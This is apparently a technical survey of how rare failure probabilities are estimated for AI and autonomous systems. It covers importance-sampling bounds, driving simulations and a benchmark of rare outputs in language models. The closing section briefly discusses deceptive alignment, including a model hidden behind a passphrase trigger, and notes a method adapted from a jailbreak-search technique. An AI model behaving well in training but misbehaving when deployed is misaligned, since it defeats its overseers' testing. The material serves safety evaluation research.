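With a constant number of first-stage tests, the upper bound can be far above the true failure probability p. The two safe tests at (12, 9) and (9, 12) give a bound of 1.23 × 10⁻⁵ whether p is 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻²⁰, and the certificate holds in both cases. To keep the bound close to p as failures get rarer, the tester has to place safe tests further out, near the boundary of the failure set.

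### What makes the bound loose

Theorem 4 deals with how much the learned set includes by mistake. It assumes that the tester draws the first-stage inputs independently from a density q on a box with sides of length M, and that q is nowhere close to zero in the box. The network ĝ is the one with the lowest average loss on the first-stage data among all networks of a given type, and g* is the one with the lowest true average loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of q that is safe but falls in the learned set is at most

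( R(g*) + 2·sup|Rₙ − R| ) / h( κ* − t·√d·L − ‖ĝ − g*‖ )

The numerator measures how badly the network fits. R(g*) is the true average loss of the best network, which is large if the networks are too simple. The second term is the largest gap between average loss on the data and true average loss over all networks of the type. It is large if the networks are flexible enough to overfit.

The denominator concerns the threshold. The function h(κ) is the smallest loss that a safe input scoring at least κ can cause, which is κ² for squared loss. Here κ* is the lowest score that g* gives to any real failure, and ‖ĝ − g*‖ is the largest difference between the two networks' scores. L measures how steeply g* can change, d is the number of inputs, and t describes how well the hull fills the safe region.

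In the proof, every safe input in the learned set scores at least the final threshold κ̂, so it causes a loss of at least h(κ̂). The average loss under q is therefore at least h(κ̂) times the fraction of q made up of such inputs. The average loss is also at most the numerator, and κ̂ is at least the expression inside h. If that expression is zero or negative, the theorem gives no useful limit.

With many inputs, the weak point is t. If q is uniform, the formula simplifies to

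t = 3M · ( (log n₁ + log(1/δ)) / n₁ )^(1/d)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the hull covers every safe input that would remain safe if each of its coordinates increased by t. For 10,000 tests and δ = 5%, t is about a tenth of M when inputs have two coordinates. With 15 coordinates, t is 1.9 times M, which is bigger than the box, so the result guarantees nothing. Bringing t below M would then take more than 300 million tests.

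This guarantee can be very pessimistic. In the example where the system fails if two exponential inputs add up to 22 or more, suppose 10,000 tests are drawn uniformly at random from a box with sides of 25. The guarantee is then that the probability outside the hull is at most about 146 times p, but the actual probability averages about 1.4 times p. So Theorem 4 is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting how loose a particular bound will be.

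The theorem also measures the excess under q, but the tester wants it under the real distribution. A small part of the box that has little probability under q can have a larger real probability than all the failures combined, especially if it extends towards ordinary inputs. Arief and colleagues suggest making the box large enough that the probability of an input falling outside it is small compared with p, and then reweighting the excess from q to the real distribution.

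The analysis also assumes independent draws from a fixed q, but the tester would probably use adaptive methods to find inputs near the boundary. In addition, a network that accurately separates safe inputs from failures has to change steeply at the boundary, which makes L large and lowers the denominator. Arief and colleagues say they know of no way to limit L and R(g*) at once.

### What happens if the assumption is wrong

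The first-stage tests also provide a check on monotonicity without further testing. If even one failing test lies inside the hull, some safe test is more extreme in every coordinate, so the failure set is not monotone. Finding no such failure is very weak evidence of monotonicity, because a small fault can easily lie between the tested points.

For example, a car's emergency brake might activate only when the vehicle ahead slows very sharply. The car might then handle the sharpest braking well but crash when that vehicle brakes slightly too gently to activate the emergency brake.

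Suppose the system in the exponential example also fails whenever the first input is between 5.5 and 5.51. This fault has a probability of about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. All 210 tests in the earlier search miss it, because they use only whole numbers for the first input. The tester still reports an upper bound of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is too low by a factor of nearly 3,700. The tester would get no warning of this error, as with the underestimates that Deep-PrAE is supposed to prevent.

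Using tests to check the monotonicity assumption would cancel the savings it provides. If the failures inside the hull have total probability η, then p is at most p̄ + η. Showing that η is below 1.23 × 10⁻⁵ takes about 244,000 plain draws without a failure inside the hull, as many as plain sampling needed without the assumption. Confidence in monotonicity therefore has to come from outside the tests, for example from the physics of braking. For their simulated driving problem, Arief and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of a 15-dimensional input space. The crash regions looked monotone in every slice, but the plots covered only pairs drawn from five of the inputs, with the others held fixed.

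The tester also has to know, for each input, which direction is more extreme. If both very high and very low values are dangerous, the tester can apply the assumption separately in each orthant, meaning each combination of high and low directions across the inputs. With 15 inputs there are 32,768 orthants, and a safe test in one doesn't rule out any failures in the others. Other kinds of input, such as the text of a prompt, have no obvious ordering.

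### Practical limits and possible extensions

The method also requires input distributions with light tails, as the mixture theorem does, and the search for dominating points needs a formula for the rate function I(x), which many multivariate distributions don't have. Arief and colleagues suggest approximating such distributions with a mixture of many Gaussians. The approximation has to be accurate far into the tails, where there are few data. If its tails are too thin, the upper bound may be too low. These restrictions come only from the second stage. The hull is valid for any distribution, so a tester with heavy-tailed inputs could estimate the probability outside it by plain sampling, provided that probability isn't too small.

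The integer programs can also be slow to solve. The number of on/off variables grows in proportion to the size of the network, but the solving time can grow exponentially in the worst case. Checking κ takes another variable for each coordinate of each safe test, so 1,000 safe tests with 15 inputs add 15,000 variables. The tester can drop any safe test whose box lies inside another's without changing the hull. Dropping others at random keeps the upper bound valid but makes it looser. Using a smaller network may also loosen the bound.

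Arief and colleagues defend the monotonicity assumption as a first step towards a theory of black-box testing. They point out that the cross-entropy method and splitting can underestimate the failure probability without warning even when failures are monotone, and that their method corrects this. They also argue that their method is more robust in practice for problems that are only close to monotone, citing their driving simulation. This evidence is experimental, since the theorem doesn't cover nearly monotone failure sets.

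For problems that are clearly not monotone, they propose training a mapping from the original inputs to new coordinates in which failures are monotone. The tester would then have to show that no failure breaks the pattern in the new coordinates, and a finite number of tests can't show that either. They also want to weaken the geometric assumption, and to alternate between the two stages so that new tests go where they would tighten the bound most.

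A weaker assumption can lower the upper bound on p only if safe tests still rule out failures across a region with positive probability. Arief and colleagues compare their assumption with the one Deo and Murthy use to stretch milder samples, which is that risk grows at a known rate far from the origin. Under that assumption, scaling up all the coordinates of a sufficiently extreme failure by the same factor gives another failure. A safe test therefore rules out failures on at most part of the line between the origin and the tested input. With two or more continuous inputs, a line has probability zero, so no finite number of safe tests could lower the upper bound on p.

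## Experiments on problems whose true answer is known

If failures are monotone, the upper bound from Deep-PrAE is on average no lower than the true failure probability. We can't tell from the theory how tight the bound is in practice, or how often the cross-entropy method and splitting go wrong. Artificial problems help answer both questions, because whoever designs the failure set can calculate its probability separately. Arief and colleagues ran one such test, in two dimensions. They picked a failure set that suits their theory and ran the competing methods themselves, so the results show that an error can happen but not how common it is on real systems. They published code and data with the journal version, so others can rerun the experiments.

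### Two faults in two dimensions

The input has two independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. The failure set has two dominating points, and the threshold γ ranges from 1 to 2. At γ = 1.8 the failure probability is 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. Plain sampling would need 2.4 × 10²⁵ runs for a relative error of 10%, which would take about 770 million years at a billion runs per second.

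The "true" value in this test is itself an estimate. Arief and colleagues computed it with 50,000 draws from a mixture that they designed with full knowledge of the failure set. If the two failure regions are roughly flat near their dominating points, the relative error of this reference value is about 2%, which is small compared with the differences between methods. Each method then had 30,000 samples:

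| Method | Result compared with the reference value |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one bell curve | About 50% too low |
| Cross-entropy, two bell curves | Close |
| Splitting | 30% to 40% too low |
| Deep-PrAE, upper and lower bounds | The bounds contain it |
| Lazy learner, upper and lower bounds | The bounds contain it, but the upper one is up to 100 times looser |
| Deep-PrAE, counting only real failures | Close |

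The single bell curve found only one of the two dominating points. Because the two faults are equally likely, missing one halves the estimated failure probability. The reported relative error was still below 5% at every threshold under 2. A tester who took 5% as the standard error would have ruled out the true value, which lies 20 standard errors above the estimate. An ordinary search produced this bad proposal, whereas the one in the theorem on hidden underestimates is placed by hand.

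A single bell curve is easy to beat, and Arief and colleagues call it an overly simplified version of cross-entropy. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes cross-entropy as refining a mixture. The two-component version did well, but its two components matched a failure set known to have two dominating points. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) calls cross-entropy efficient if the tester uses a suitable family of proposals. With a black box, the tester has no direct way to know which family is suitable.

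The shortfall for splitting is harder to interpret. Reaching a probability of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ takes about 23 stages that each cut the probability to a tenth, so 30,000 samples allow roughly 1,300 per stage. Even if the draws at every stage were independent, the final estimate would have a relative error of about 40%, so a single run could be 30% or 40% too low by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation if the shortfall was about the same at every threshold, as the summary by Arief and colleagues suggests. In that case, the Markov chain may not have moved far enough.

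Deep-PrAE took its 10,000 first-stage samples from the single-bell-curve run that had missed a fault, and its bounds still contained the reference value. This is good evidence that the method can correct for a bad search, but weaker evidence for the monotonicity assumption, because the failure set was designed to be monotone.

The bounds also depend on Arief and colleagues' assumption that failures occur only where both coordinates are zero or positive. Zero is ten standard deviations below the mean, so the chance that at least one coordinate is negative is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, nearly four times the failure probability at γ = 1.8. An upper bound close to the true failure probability is therefore possible only if the tester already knows that no input with a negative coordinate fails.

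At γ = 2, the lazy learner's upper bound had a reported relative error of more than 500%, compared with around 40% for Deep-PrAE. Even so, noise alone probably doesn't explain why its upper bound was so much higher, because by Markov's inequality an estimate has at most a 1% chance of coming out 100 times above its own mean. (The percentages are only useful for comparing methods, since Arief and colleagues don't say whether these figures are squared.)

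### Failures outside a ball

Two components were enough for two faults, but some failure sets don't split into a few separate faults. If a system fails everywhere outside a ball centred on the mean, every point on the ball's surface is a dominating point. Suppose the input has five independent Gaussian coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the ball has a radius of 6.7. The squared distance from the mean then follows a chi-square distribution, which gives a failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

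The tester needs well over a hundred bell curves to cover the surface of such a ball, even with no overlap, if each curve keeps the spread of the original input and covers the surface out to three standard deviations from the curve's centre. A mixture of 25 would leave more than 80% of the surface uncovered.

Letting the components vary in width also makes the family more flexible. A single bell curve at the centre of the ball, three times as wide as the input distribution, reaches the surface in every direction. By direct calculation, sampling from it takes about 1,700 draws for a relative error of 10%, compared with more than six billion for plain sampling. One wide component does better than dozens of narrow ones on this failure set, but for the system that fails only at 5 and above, a narrow component at 5 does better than a wide one at zero. The tester would have to know something about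 the shape of the failure set to choose between them.

Deep-PrAE avoids the choice by replacing the curved surface with the flat pieces of a ReLU network. The learned set then has finitely many dominating points, and the search can find them all. A larger network can approximate the ball more closely, but it usually has more dominating points, so the search takes longer.

### Neural networks and random forests

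Deep-PrAE relies on finding every dominating point of a neural network. Bai, Huang and two colleagues (2020), all of whom also worked on Deep-PrAE, tested that part separately in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*. Their search uses every weight of the network or every split in the forest (a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees), so the models are not black boxes. The search and the mixture are otherwise the same as in Deep-PrAE.

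Bai and colleagues proved that the relative variance of this mixture grows at most polynomially as the threshold rises, for any piecewise linear model whose output can exceed every threshold. Many ReLU networks meet this condition, but random forests do not. A forest averages a finite number of stored values, so its output has a maximum, and the failure probability is zero for any threshold above it. The evidence for forests is therefore mainly experimental. In the experiments, Bai and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and made failures rarer by shrinking the variance of the input.

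The first two problems have two inputs, each between 0 and 5. Bai and colleagues evaluated a formula at 2,601 grid points and trained a forest of three trees and a small neural network to imitate it. They compared their mixture with a proposal that draws points evenly from the whole square, using 50,000 draws for each. The even proposal is inefficient, but it provides an independent check because it samples every sizeable region of a small square. The two methods gave similar estimates in every case.

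In the first problem, the failure set has one dominating point. For the forest, the relative error of a single draw rose from about 2.5 to 5 with the mixture and from 5 to 40 with the even proposal as failures got rarer. For the network, it rose from about 2.5 to 10 with the mixture and from 5 to 55 with the even proposal. The number of draws needed is proportional to the square of the relative error, so in the rarest cases the mixture needed about 64 times fewer draws for the forest and 30 times fewer for the network. The check was also weakest in those cases. After 50,000 draws, the even proposal still had a relative error of about 18% for the forest and 25% for the network, so it could have exposed only a large mistake.

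These estimates are for the trained models, whose failure probabilities can differ a lot from that of the formula they imitate. The most likely failure is 4.04 units from the mean for the forest, 4.26 for the network and 4.15 for the formula itself. With an input variance of 0.25, for example, the input density at the forest's most likely failure is about six times higher than at the formula's, and at the network's it is about six times lower. Someone who trained a network on a black box and estimated the network's failure probability perfectly could still be wrong about the black box's by a similar factor. Deep-PrAE's threshold adjustment is meant to ensure that this error overestimates the failure probability rather than underestimating it.

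The second problem has two separate failure regions, and the search found a dominating point in each. The single-draw relative error of the even proposal was twice that of the mixture in the least rare cases and five to six times as high in the rarest, where the even proposal would need 25 to 36 times as many draws for the same accuracy. The problem is probably a weak test of whether a method can avoid missing a failure region, because the second region is much further from the mean than the first. For the forest, the distances are 4.15 and 5.16. With an input variance of 1, the density at the second dominating point is about 110 times lower than at the first, and the gap widens as the variance shrinks. A proposal that omitted the second point would probably have given nearly the same estimate.

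The largest test used real data from the MAGIC telescope, which records showers of particles in the atmosphere. The task was to tell showers caused by gamma rays from those caused by other cosmic rays, using ten measurements of each image. Bai and colleagues trained two models on 15,000 of the 19,020 images. A forest of ten trees classified 85.6% of the remaining images correctly, and a network with two layers of 20 neurons classified 87%. Bai and colleagues then took one image that both models got right, added Gaussian noise to its ten measurements and estimated how often the noise changed each model's answer.

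The search found 53 dominating points for the forest and 217 for the network. The noise variance ranged from 0.03 to 0.1, and each estimate used 50,000 draws. Bai and colleagues call the estimates very accurate because the 95% confidence intervals were narrow. But in the two-dimensional test, sampling from a single bell curve also gave a small estimated error, although its estimate was half the true value. The better reason to trust the telescope results is that the search continues until it has covered the whole failure set, which is possible only because the model is known. Bai and colleagues report no comparison with plain sampling for this task, even at the largest variance, where plain sampling would have needed the fewest draws.

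## Simulated driving, where the true answer is unknown

Driving simulation was an early use of importance sampling on AI systems. The tester keeps the driving software fixed and samples what happens around it, such as where the other vehicles start and how their drivers behave. Each test is one simulated drive, and a crash or a near miss counts as a failure. Unlike in an artificial problem designed to have a known answer, nobody can calculate the true failure probability to check the estimate. The best check is a very long run of plain sampling, which only works if failures are common enough to show up in a few million drives.

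### Following a braking car

Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on a car that follows a human-driven one for 60 seconds. The lead driver picks a new throttle setting every four seconds from a Gaussian centred on the previous setting, so each drive has 15 random inputs. The following car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets its acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the difference in speed between the two cars. The failure set is complicated, but the test doesn't include a learned driving system. The following car can brake at up to 2γ metres per second squared, so crashes get rarer as the threshold γ rises.

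Each method had 10,000 samples. Plain sampling produced no crash at any setting, which by the rule of three shows only that the crash probability is below about 3 in 10,000. At γ = 1, Deep-PrAE's learned failure set had 42 dominating points. The lazy learner had 5,644, and finding them took about four times as long. Its relative error was about three times as high.

Arief and colleagues say that Deep-PrAE's bounds were tighter, "10⁻² vs 10⁻⁶ in general", but they don't explain these figures. The figures may be ratios of the lower bound to the upper bound. If so, even Deep-PrAE's upper bound was about 100 times its lower bound.

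They also estimate that Deep-PrAE needs only 1,000 simulated drives, and about 400 seconds in total, to assess whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ at γ = 1. Its relative error would be around 1%, and plain sampling would take 3.7 months. But the 1% describes only the random noise in estimating the bound. If the figure is squared, as their definition implies, it corresponds to 10% here. More second-stage draws reduce this noise with little computation, but they don't bring the bound closer to the true crash probability. A bound 100 times too high can still have a relative error of 1%. Plain sampling estimates the crash probability itself, so the two computing times are for estimating different quantities.

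### Are the lower estimates wrong?

Splitting and the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve both gave stable estimates. Cross-entropy with 64 bell curves and the version of Deep-PrAE that counts only real crashes both gave higher ones. Arief and colleagues conclude that the two lower estimates are too low, because the two higher ones also lack an efficiency certificate and so could themselves be too low.

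This inference is reasonable because missing a group of failures lowers the estimate in almost every run, whereas a large overestimate is rare. The larger the gap between the estimates, the stronger the inference. By Markov's inequality, a single estimate more than 20 times the single-bell-curve figure would reject that figure with 95% confidence. If the estimate were only twice as high, the tester would need about five independent runs with estimates at least that high in every run.

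None of this shows that the higher estimates are correct, since all four methods could have missed the same crashes. If crashes are monotone, a Deep-PrAE lower bound above the two low estimates would be stronger evidence, but Arief and colleagues don't make that argument. They could also have weakened the brakes until plain sampling produced crashes, then compared the other methods' estimates with the plain sampling estimate.

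The evidence that crashes are monotone is also limited. The two-dimensional slices cover only 10 of the 105 possible pairs of actions, all from the first 20 seconds.

There is also a physical reason to doubt that the task is monotone. At γ = 1, the following car needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but only about six metres from 5 metres per second, where its target gap is 9.5 metres. If the lead car first slows down gently, hard braking later may be harmless, although the same braking at full speed would cause a crash. Making an early action more extreme would then prevent a crash, which monotonicity rules out. Arief and colleagues themselves call the task only close to monotone.

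### Driving tests with a plain-sampling check

In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) gave up the guaranteed upper bound to get closer to the true probability. Like Deep-PrAE, their method, Deep IS, trains a classifier on earlier tests and builds a proposal from its dominating points, but it omits the threshold adjustment and counts only real failures. In their driving test, one vehicle cuts in ahead of the automated car while another tailgates it. The random inputs are 120 numbers that give the relative positions and speeds of both vehicles at 15 moments over nine seconds.

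The reference value comes from a million plain runs and is about 2 × 10⁻⁵:

| Method | Result divided by reference | Runs for 20% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1 | 431,210 |
| Deep IS | 1.01 | 178,832 |
| Deep-PrAE upper bound | 5.33 | 32,044 |
| Deep-PrAE upper bound, repeated search | 2.49 | 40,231 |

Plain sampling needed only 2.4 times as many runs as Deep IS. The Deep IS estimate was within 1% of the reference, but this is partly luck, because the reference comes from a million runs with about 20 crashes and so has a standard error of over 20%.

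Both upper bounds were above the reference, as they should be. The repeated search adds first-stage tests around the dominating points found so far and then retrains the classifier. This halved the bound but roughly doubled the computing time. Arief, Cen and colleagues warn that the bound gets looser very quickly as the number of inputs grows.

The reported gains are much larger for a neural network that recognises traffic signs. The random input is Gaussian noise on every pixel of a 32-by-32 image. Deep IS needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling at one noise level, and 659 times fewer at a lower one where errors were rarer. But for the 659 figure, the number of plain samples was calculated from a formula that depends on the failure probability, not measured in actual runs. If Deep IS supplied that probability and underestimated it, plain sampling would appear to need more samples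 than it does, and the gain would be overstated.

The estimate may be too low because the search for dominating points was stopped after 72 hours, with 100 points found and many more remaining. Leaving out points did little harm in Bai and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment, but in that experiment plain sampling confirmed the estimates at the higher noise levels. In the traffic-sign test at the higher noise level, the evaluation run of 100,000 plain samples contained one error, which is consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.25 to 56 per million.

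An earlier paper, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), tested complete driving systems, including one that steers using simulated camera images. Each simulation had six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of a California highway. The system under test drove one vehicle, and a neural network that imitates human drivers drove the other five. The random inputs were the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, and 404 weights of the imitation network, which change how the other drivers behave. A drive counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell to a set threshold.

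The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as plain sampling. For a driving system based on lidar (laser range sensing), O'Kelly and colleagues compared its estimates with 1.3 million plain runs. The figures are dangerous drives per million, with standard errors:

| Threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
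| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

At the lowest threshold, plain simulation would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match the cross-entropy method's standard error. At the highest threshold there is no gain. The comparison also leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs used to learn the proposal, which is five times as many runs as the final estimate used. The gain is modest partly because the proposal was kept close to the real distribution. The mean of each network weight could move by at most 0.01, which avoided numerical problems and kept the other drivers' behavior reasonably humanlike.

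At a threshold of 0.19, the cross-entropy estimate is about 2.5 standard errors below the long plain run. The results for the camera-based system are more worrying, because with 50,000 runs per method, the cross-entropy estimate was 33% to 56% lower than the plain one at all four thresholds. At one threshold the gap was again about 2.5 standard errors. (These results are captioned as being for the lidar system, but from the text and the figures they appear to be for the camera-based one.)

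The estimates at different thresholds share the same runs, so they aren't four separate pieces of evidence. But a proposal that misses some failures would produce this pattern. O'Kelly and colleagues call the cross-entropy estimate better calibrated because its standard error is smaller, but they have no plain-sampling run long enough to confirm this.

### Rockets, racing games and runways

A better-checked comparison comes from Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. Their method is related to splitting. But where splitting discards every run that doesn't reach the current threshold, neural bridge sampling makes such runs gradually less likely. At stage k it samples from a density proportional to

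f(x) · exp( −βₖ · d(x) )

where d(x) is how far the run is from failing, and zero if it fails. As βₖ rises from one stage to the next, the samples concentrate on failures. A neural network also reshapes each stage's distribution to look more like a Gaussian, which helps the Markov chain move around. The method uses the gradient of the safety score, so it needs more than black-box access. If the simulator doesn't provide the gradient, the tester can fit a model of the score and use the model's gradient.

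The tests covered three systems. In MountainCar, a standard control problem, a weak car has to climb out of a valley. In the rocket test, wind gusts described by 100 random numbers push a landing rocket off course, and the rocket fails if it lands more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad. In the racing test, two neural-network drivers race on random tracks, and a very low score counts as a failure.

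Every method had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 runs. The reference values come from 50 million plain runs, or two million for racing, where one run takes up to a minute. Sinha and colleagues report squared errors over ten trials, and the table gives their square roots:

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
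| First rocket | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Second rocket | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| First racing driver | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Second racing driver | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

(The racing figures cover only the variation between trials, because the reference values are themselves uncertain. They would not reveal an estimate that was too low every time.)

Splitting worked well for the rockets, hardly helped with racing, and did worse than plain sampling on MountainCar, where the failure region's very irregular shape makes it hard for the Markov chain to move through. A tester with a black box wouldn't know in advance which of these cases applied. The racing results also show why estimating rare failures is worthwhile, since the two drivers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed about 2.6 times as often as the other.

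In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) studied a neural network that detects runways for landing aircraft. A simulator rendered the runway from a random approach angle and distance, and each test recorded only whether the network found the runway. The researchers fitted the results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untested inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They then chose new tests where the model was uncertain, where it placed the edge of a failure region, or where it predicted that failure was likely. Finally, they estimated the failure probability by importance sampling on the fitted model, which takes very little compute to run.

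They report more accurate estimates with "orders of magnitude fewer samples". They also say the method was supplementing the US aviation regulator's process for certifying the machine-learning parts of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

Like Deep-PrAE, this method estimates the probability of a learned failure set, but it doesn't enlarge that set to ensure it contains every failure. A small fault between the tested points would therefore make the estimate too low. Instead of monotonicity, the Gaussian process assumes that nearby inputs give similar results, over a distance that Moss and colleagues set in advance. This assumption is easier to accept with two inputs, where a few hundred tests can cover the space quite densely, than with the roughly 500 inputs in the highway simulation.

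### Training the traffic to cause failures

More recent driving research often trains the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) does this with dense reinforcement learning, which concentrates training on safety-critical moments. Feng and colleagues introduced the method in *Nature* in 2023. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites it as evidence that learned methods can expose failures.

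To estimate a probability from traffic trained in this way, the tester has to record how much more likely the training made each manoeuvre and multiply the resulting weights over the whole drive. As with the token-by-token mixtures for language models, limiting the weight of each step doesn't usefully limit the product. When drives are long and involve many vehicles, a few drives could dominate the estimate unless the trained vehicles depart from normal behaviour only at a few critical moments.

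### When the simulator differs from the road

All these estimates and bounds describe the simulator. O'Kelly and colleagues say the failure probability is meaningful only if the tester can estimate the real distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the simulated and real distributions could lead to overconfidence.

Rare failures make this problem worse because their probability depends on the tails of the input distribution. In the bell-curve example with failures at 5 and above, suppose the real standard deviation is 1.01 instead of 1. The failure probability is then 29% higher, so a 1% error in the standard deviation matters more than the 10% sampling error the tester worked to achieve. If the real standard deviation is 1.1, failures are almost ten times as common.

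Traffic models are least reliable in the tails. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their imitation networks on videos of ordinary highway traffic, then fitted a Gaussian to the weights of several trained networks and sampled from it to get a range of drivers. The cross-entropy method searches for weights that make these drivers more dangerous. The estimated probability of such drivers depends on the fitted Gaussian, and few of the recorded drivers may have behaved that way.

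Other researchers had formally proved that the MountainCar controller succeeds from every starting position in a certain range, as long as the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, the controller failed about 16 times in a million. These failures don't contradict the proof, because it didn't cover a moving start.

To see how closely a simulator must match reality, let d be the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any set of inputs. If the simulated failure probability is p, the real one can be as high as p + d. A bound of 10⁻⁸ in simulation therefore implies a bound of about that size on the road only if d is at most about 10⁻⁸.

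Suppose real drivers do something once in a million drives that the simulated drivers never do, and the automated car always crashes when it happens. The real crash probability is at least one in a million, whatever the crash probability in simulation. By the rule of three, ruling out behaviour this frequent with 95% confidence takes about three million recorded drives in which it never occurs. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated drives needed, but not the number of recorded ones. Also, d covers only the inputs. If the simulated brakes or cameras work differently from the real ones, the failure set changes too.

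Importance sampling lets the tester try a different traffic model without running the simulator again. The tester puts the new density into the weights and recomputes the estimate. This works only if the proposal also covers the failures that matter under the new model, and reweighting can't correct for wrong physics in the simulator.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two other precautions. One is to calculate the highest failure probability over a range of plausible input distributions, although the tester still has to decide how wide that range should be. The other is to monitor the system in use for conditions that the simulator didn't include.

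## Language models: rare failures across prompts

A tester may want to know how often prompts of a certain kind lead a language model to produce a bad output. If the model always picks its highest-scoring next token, its answer to each prompt is fixed, so all the randomness comes from the prompts.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a version of this problem small enough to find the right answers by brute force. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes such estimates could help prevent the worst behaviour of AI systems, as it explains in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. One concern is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training but badly once it finds signs that it is in real use. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to give some probability to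 any input the model could meet, then estimating how often the model would act catastrophically.

The probabilities could be extremely small. If a model misbehaved only after one particular 20-token passphrase, and the vocabulary had about 48,000 tokens, roughly one uniformly random input in 10⁹⁴ would trigger the misbehavior.

### A benchmark built from single tokens

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They defined eight input distributions, each producing inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. Examples are strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words and fragments of Python code. Each token is drawn independently at random, except for a few fixed ones. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a "failure" occurs when one chosen target token gets the highest logit. The target tokens are harmless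 stand-ins for a rare bad output.

To get the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 65,000 model runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

The first importance sampler, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, changes the probability of each token separately. At position i it draws token x with probability proportional to

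fᵢ(x) · exp( sᵢ(x)/T )

Here fᵢ is the real distribution at that position, and T controls how strongly the sampler departs from it. The score sᵢ(x) is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to that token, which approximates how much the token raises the logit. The scores and the proposal depend on each other, so the sampler updates both over 256 batches. The sampler can't represent combinations of tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, for example, changing either position alone does little to raise it.

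The second, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, scores the whole input. Its proposal distribution is proportional to f(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T), where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit. A Markov chain samples from this distribution by replacing one token at a time, using gradients to choose promising replacements. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding prompts that bypass a model's safety training.

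The chain doesn't provide the constant that makes the proposal's probabilities sum to one, so the sampler estimates it from the same draws. The final estimate is in effect the total weight of the failing draws divided by the total weight of all draws. It can therefore also be too high if the chain rarely visits the ordinary inputs that carry the largest weights, so the lower limit from Markov's inequality doesn't strictly apply. Wu and Hilton report that most of the error came from other steps.

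Both samplers need gradients from inside the model, so they require more than black-box access.

### Estimating without finding a failure

An importance sampler that finds no failing input gives an estimated failure probability of zero. Wu and Hilton designed activation extrapolation to work even in that case. It fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that distribution would produce the target output.

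In its final step, each of these models computes the logits from a list of 512 numbers called an activation. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD, records the activations for 65,536 random inputs and transforms them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then splits each activation into a part a along one direction and a remainder b. The direction points to the activation that would be the most likely failure if activations were Gaussian, so that activation plays the role of a dominating point.

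QLD then combines every a with every b, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these for which the model would output the target token. Sorting the a parts makes it possible to count them without checking every pair.

QLD helps most when the two parts, a and b, contribute equally. In a simple Gaussian example with p = 10⁻⁹, it then needs about 32,000 samples to get a positive estimate. If b contributes twice as much as a, it needs about 100,000. If only one part matters, it needs a billion, the same as plain sampling.

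QLD treats a and b as independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its estimates improved but levelled off while still worse than the importance samplers'. More samples would have removed random error, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

As a simple baseline, they also fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

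### What the benchmark found

To compare an estimate p̂ with the true p, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so an error on a one-in-a-billion token counts as much as the same relative error on a common one. It is also larger for underestimates, at 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

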